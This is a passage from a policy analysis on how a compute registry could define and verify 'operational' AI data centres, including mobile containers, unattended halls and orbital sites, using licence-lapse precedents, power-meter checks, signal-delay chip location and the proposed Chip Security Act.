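Other owners have given up their licences when they faced a hearing. RadioInsight's *FCC Report 9/16* describes two stations in Virginia that had broadcast for 66 and 357 days in almost ten years, at 30 watts and 6 watts. Their owner returned both licences after the FCC ordered a hearing.

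A rule that counts consecutive idle days is easy to satisfy with a token effort. If the rule prohibited 12 consecutive months of inactivity at Millrace, Corran could comply by switching on one rack every June. Counting total energy use over the year would make that pointless, but officials would still have to decide how much use is enough. The FCC has made similar decisions about radio stations case by case. According to RadioInsight, it gave a one-year renewal to a station that was silent for 52% of its license term.

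Station owners can offer many kinds of records as evidence that they were on the air. In a 2018 case, the licensee sent the FCC utility bills, engineers' reports, advertising contracts and cancelled cheques. For a data centre, as in the Medicare appeals, proof of rent payments would be much weaker evidence than utility bills.

### Test signals and real customers

The FCC has stricter wording for many other wireless licences, such as those for mobile phone networks. Under the rule, as published on FindLaw, a licence ends automatically if the holder permanently discontinues service. "Permanently" means 180 consecutive days without service for licences that cover a geographic area, and 365 for public safety licences and those tied to particular sites.

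A commercial mobile company must serve at least one subscriber who isn't affiliated with it, so it can't keep its licence by selling a phone contract to its own subsidiary. Nor can it keep the licence by running a "channel keeper", a device that transmits test signals or tones. For a broadcaster, by contrast, one day on the air is enough to restart the period after which its licence lapses.

Microsoft's software gives chips extra work to smooth out power use. An operator could run similar filler jobs to make an idle hall look busy, much as a channel keeper makes an unused radio channel look active. A registry could ask for evidence of jobs that somebody wanted done, but it shouldn't insist on an outside customer, because a company that trains models on its own chips may not have one. The wireless rule similarly requires an unaffiliated subscriber only from commercial mobile providers.

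A licensee that needs longer can apply for an extension at least 30 days before its time runs out. Applying automatically adds at least 30 days, so the licensee doesn't lose its licence while officials are reading the application. The same rule would suit a data centre waiting for a replacement transformer.

Wireless licences also end automatically if the holder fails to meet construction or coverage requirements, according to the eCFR. This is a good model for "planned" entries in a compute registry. A developer that promised to open a facility in 2027 would have to show progress by a set date or lose its "planned" status, and nobody would have to prove that it had abandoned the project.

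### Lapse or revocation

Letting entries lapse by default is much cheaper because the agency doesn't need to prove anything. In 2010 the FAA estimated that processing a renewal would cost it $5.82. The FCC calls the hearings that the 12-month rule replaces "lengthy and resource-intensive".

Lapse is also faster than a hearing once the expiry date arrives. The FAA could schedule an N-number for cancellation about 90 days after expiry, whereas Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC to Hold Hearing to Determine Whether to Deny License Renewal* (2017) reports a commissioner's remark that cases before an administrative law judge can take years. But if an owner scraps an aircraft a month after renewing and tells nobody, the entry could now stay on the register for almost seven years. An official who has evidence that an entry is false should revoke the registration rather than wait for it to lapse.

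Lapse also removes honest operators who miss a letter and keeps dishonest ones who reply on time. Revocation can remove the dishonest ones, but only if somebody investigates them. More frequent renewal causes more honest operators to lapse. If an honest operator has a 1% chance of missing any one renewal, its chance of missing at least one in seven years is 1% with seven-year renewal and about 7% with yearly renewal.

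Those mistakes matter less if they are easy to reverse. An owner who forgets to renew an aircraft's registration can't fly it until the FAA registers it again, and a broadcaster whose licence expires may never get it back. A compute registry could impose a much milder consequence by deactivating the entry only until the operator replied and the electricity supplier's figures agreed.

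## An operational standard for mobile and thinly staffed compute sites

Comparing an operator's reply with the electricity supplier's figures works well for Millrace, which has one address and one grid meter. It works less well for a container of GPUs that can leave on a lorry, or a hall that runs for weeks with nobody inside. Companies have also applied to put data centres in orbit, where inspectors can't visit them.

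### Sites that move or run themselves

A container data centre leaves the factory with its racks, cooling and power equipment installed. Uptime Institute's *Modular data centers look to solve the challenges of AI* (2026) traces the idea to the prefabricated equipment rooms of mobile phone networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Data centre versions started at tens or hundreds of kilowatts and have grown to several megawatts.

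Scientific Computing World's *Runware packs 1MW of AI inference into a 20-foot container* describes a one-megawatt unit that holds about 1,200 GPUs, or 0.83 kilowatts per GPU. Millrace uses about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate a megawatt would run only about 480 B200s, so the unit must use chips that draw much less power than the B200.

The American company Armada sells a larger unit, the Leviathan. According to W.Media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut* (2026), Fossefall, which plans to build AI capacity in the Nordic countries, is getting five of them, each with up to 1.77 megawatts of IT power. Armada also makes a 10-megawatt prefabricated data centre that goes inside an existing building, where satellite analysts could easily miss it.

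Containers can start up quickly. *These data centers can 'plug and play' into power plants* (Plautz, 2025) reports that a Leviathan takes weeks to set up, even in remote places, and can use energy that would otherwise go to waste. Data Centre Magazine describes smaller units that Duos Edge AI trucked to Corpus Christi, Texas, and switched on within days. A container like that could run at a new site for over a week before Norway's two-week deadline for reporting changes passes.

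Barges are rarer than containers. Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data centre of about 7 megawatts on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. A tug could tow a barge away in hours, but the new berth would need a large power connection, so barges will probably move less often than containers.

Norway's six working cryptocurrency mines average about 33 megawatts. An operator that converts a mine to AI keeps the site but has to replace the specialised mining machines, which can't train AI models, and may do so one hall at a time. During the conversion, a single electricity meter may cover both kinds of machine. Many miners also switch off when electricity is expensive, so a week of low power use at a half-converted mine is weak evidence of how much AI training is happening there.

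A remotely run hall can be any size. Technicians have to visit to replace parts, but engineers elsewhere can do most other work over the network. In an extreme case, Microsoft left more than 800 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020.

Almost all orbital data centres are still only planned. On 25 November 2026 the FCC let SpaceX launch up to one million satellites for computing. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* reports that the first design has a 120-kilowatt computing payload. At Millrace's power per chip, that would power about 58 B200s, or 145 H100-equivalents. Each satellite would have about nine times the computing capacity of the draft treaty's threshold for a listed cluster.

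SpaceX expects its first launches as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. But it has cautioned that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX wins government approval to launch space data centres*.

Its competitors are at an early stage too. Starcloud has applied to launch 88,000 satellites and had launched one, carrying an H100, by March 2026, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Another start-up, Orbital, has applied to launch 100,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each and plans to launch the first full-scale one in 2028 (Mediasat's *Стартап Orbital подав заявку на розгортання 100 000 орбітальних дата-центрів* (2026)). Blue Origin was still waiting for approval in late November. Google launched a test satellite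 in October with four of its own AI chips and 1 kilowatt of solar power.

### A draft standard

No law or proposal appears to define "operational" for an AI site that moves or runs without staff. For satellites, the closest is SpaceX's licence, which requires the company to deploy and operate its first satellite by 25 November 2033 or lose the authorisation, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That condition shows whether the project has started, but not whether a particular satellite still works five years later. Medicare fully defines "operational", but its definition depends on opening hours and on-site staff.

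The standard below is therefore new, although most of its parts come from older systems. Its time limits and percentages are starting points that an authority should adjust after trying them.

| Element | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Identified unit and home base | Each hall, container, barge or satellite has a permanent number, a list of its chips' serial numbers and a current location. The operator also has a fixed address for letters and records. |
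| Responsible operator | A named company acknowledges questions within 24 hours and answers them within five working days. |
| Installed and powered equipment | The declared chips are in racks with power, cooling and a network connection, and can run a test job. |
| Recent activity | In the past 90 days the unit used at least 10% of the electricity it would use at full load, or passed a full-load test. |
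| Notice before a move | The operator reports a move 14 days ahead and confirms the new location within two working days of arrival. |
| Access | Someone with keys and login rights meets an inspector within 24 hours of a call. |

A unit that meets all six requirements is "operating". If it lacks only recent activity, its status changes to "suspended". If the operator doesn't answer or won't let the inspector in, the authority deactivates the entry and marks it "unverified". The entry stays on the register in every case.

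The standard applies to each unit separately, so a campus with one working hall out of five has one operating entry.

A mobile unit also needs its own meter. A container beside a power plant may use electricity that never passes through a utility's meter, and a container that moves will change suppliers. A sealed meter would travel with the container and send readings straight to the authority. It would be weaker evidence than a utility's meter because the operator possesses it all year.

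The authority can also use electricity readings to check that the operator still controls the machines. Suppose an official phones Corran and asks it to cut Millrace's load by 10% between 2.00 and 2.30 that afternoon. If the supplier's meter shows the drop at the right time, whoever answered the phone can control the machines or reach someone who does. A company that sold its hosting contract in June would have trouble doing this. The official should choose the time at random and keep the cut small enough to avoid disrupting customers.

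The 10% activity requirement is low because it is meant to find empty and abandoned units. An idle server can draw more than 10% of its maximum power, so meeting the requirement doesn't prove that anyone is using the chips. But switching on one rack for a day wouldn't be enough to meet it.

Twenty-four hours' notice would give an operator time to drive a container away. The inspector should therefore be outside the fence before calling to announce the visit, and should ask for a live meter reading and a short test job straight away. Once inside, the inspector should be able to see any other room within two hours, as under the nuclear Additional Protocol.

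Satellites need a different version of the standard. Their location is an orbit, which radar can track, and the inspector would visit the control centre. The inspector also has to count the chips before launch. That count should stay useful for longer than a count made on the ground, because chips may fail in orbit but nobody can easily remove or add any.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

An authority can also check a chip's location without visiting. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to answer. The chip's answer also proves its identity, which modern GPUs can do with a secret cryptographic key stored inside them.

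Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way, so:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. The chip may be much closer, because cables take indirect routes and both the network equipment and the chip need time to respond.

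Suppose an operator declares a chip in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, and a server in neighbouring Singapore gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 500 km of Singapore. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, because a reply over fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur or part of Indonesia. If a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city, so it isn't in Johor Bahru, which is about 300 km away.

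A careful authority would allow for faster routes. Radio signals in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a good radio link could answer in 5 milliseconds from up to 750 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

An operator can delay a chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and it is suspicious if the same chip used to answer quickly. Copying the chip's key is a more serious way to cheat. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer in Johor could then answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

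Even a genuine response from a chip can't distinguish Unit 4 from the tyre warehouse next door or show who controls the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that chips don't respond when they are off, so the method provides little information during shipping and storage.

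The method would detect a container's move across a continent but could easily miss one across town. A satellite in a 500 km orbit would be within 750 km of a given landmark server for only about two and a half minutes on a pass directly overhead, so radar is a more practical way to locate it.

Signal delay is still good value. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software. Only physical inspections and signal delay met their standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The researchers would use inspections mainly to follow up. Avellar similarly suggests starting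 with signal delay and sending someone when the results look odd.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks for exported chips. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

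A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Signal-delay checks would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or regular statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips. The department could choose different methods for different regions.

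The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. This would be close to a worldwide register of American AI chips, although it would leave out chips inside the United States and wouldn't show whether a site was operational. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) makes two criticisms that seem right. The record is optional but should be mandatory, and the "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice.

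In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

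On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A program on each server sends data to Nvidia, and newer chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify location.

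None of these measures would stop a chip from working. The June text says that it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites this in the act's defence. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before going online. Revoking a registry entry could then switch off the equipment, which it otherwise couldn't do.

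### Four test cases

**A 2-megawatt container that moves twice a year** counts as operating except while in transit. It could hold about 960 B200s. If it usually runs at 60% of full load and a move takes three weeks, it would still use 46% of its full-load electricity over the 90 days that include the move, far above the 10% minimum. While it is in transit, the register should show "suspended", with both addresses and an expected arrival date.

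The likely error in a mobile site's entry is an outdated location. If the container moves twice a year and the operator reports each move a month late, the address will be wrong for about 60 days a year, or 16% of the time. An inspector who finds a bare concrete pad should ask where the container went before concluding that the site has closed. If it has crossed a border, the first country's register should keep the entry until the new country's authority confirms that the container has arrived, because otherwise it could disappear from both registers.

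**An unattended hall** counts as operating if its meter shows normal use and its operator answers, passes the load test and sends someone with keys in time. Inspectors are likely to err by failing a working hall because nobody opened the door, as probably happened to some real businesses during Medicare's South Florida visits.

The person who answers may work for a monitoring company that can read the hall's alarms but can't let anyone in or control the servers. The operator should name the people who can do both, and say which country they work in, as Finland's bill would require for remote staff.

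**A finished hall with its chips still in boxes** counts as under construction, because the chips can't run a test job and so the hall fails the equipment requirement. The authority could easily mark it "operating" by mistake, since the cooling may be running for tests and the operator can produce genuine delivery records.

Leaving the chips out of the register because the hall isn't operating would be worse. Boxed chips are the easiest to ship elsewhere, and they can't respond to a landmark server. The remedy, as at Speedmatrix's data centre, is to record the chips' serial numbers on delivery, seal the crates if possible and return after 90 days.

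**A site idle for repairs** stays "operating" during a short outage but becomes "suspended" during a long one. If a transformer failure shuts down a site that has been running at 70% of full load, its average electricity use over the past 90 days would fall below the 10% minimum after about 77 days. A week-long cooling failure like the one at Abilene would leave the average well above that minimum. If the operator already knows the repair will take six months, it should report the suspension within 30 days.

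The authority is likely to believe for too long that a site is being repaired. A company that has run out of money has a motive to say that it is waiting for a part. The authority should ask every six months for evidence that repairs are under way, such as a paid order for a transformer or an engineer's report. It should also check the chips' serial numbers, because chips are easy to remove from a site with no power.

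### Cost, secrecy, spare capacity and splitting

Small operators will object to the cost. Suppose a meter, an on-call technician and the paperwork cost $20,000 a year per unit (an invented figure). The servers in a 2-megawatt container are worth about $52 million, based on the earlier cost estimates for Malaysia, so the standard would cost 0.04% of their value each year. For a university with three eight-chip H100 servers worth about $750,000, the same cost would be 2.7%. I would ask the university only for a contact who answers and a yearly confirmation, and apply the other requirements only to units above about half a megawatt.

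Operators also have good reasons to keep locations secret. A list of unattended containers, each holding tens of millions of dollars of chips and small enough to move by lorry, would help thieves. The public register could give just the region, operator and status, with exact addresses in a restricted file. Signal-delay checks help a little because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, they can confirm a chip's general location without revealing the building. But outsiders can't spot wrong addresses in a restricted file, which is also a drawback of the EU's confidential database.

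Operators could fairly object that any activity test counts against spare capacity. Runware says that it can redirect work to other containers if one loses power, cooling or its network connection. That is possible only if the others have room, so an operator may want to keep a container nearly idle as a backup. The full-load test is meant to allow for this, since an hour at full power every 90 days would keep a working backup "operating". The authority could choose the hour. If the operator forgot the test, the container would become "suspended" but stay on the register, and passing a test would restore its status.

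The hardest problem is that operators can split their equipment across sites. An operator could put twelve 1-megawatt containers in twelve yards, each far below California's 10-megawatt threshold, and run them as one service. The authority should add up the capacity of all the units that one operator controls or that share work over a network, much as the American remote-access rule does for linked data centres. An operator could try to get around this by setting up a separate company for each container, but officials might still notice that all twelve companies bought chips from the same supplier and share a phone number.

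If the companies bought their chips separately and used different staff, the authority would probably miss the connection. A lower threshold would require each container to be registered without anyone having to prove that the companies were connected, but it would also cover many of the small operators with the best case for an exemption.
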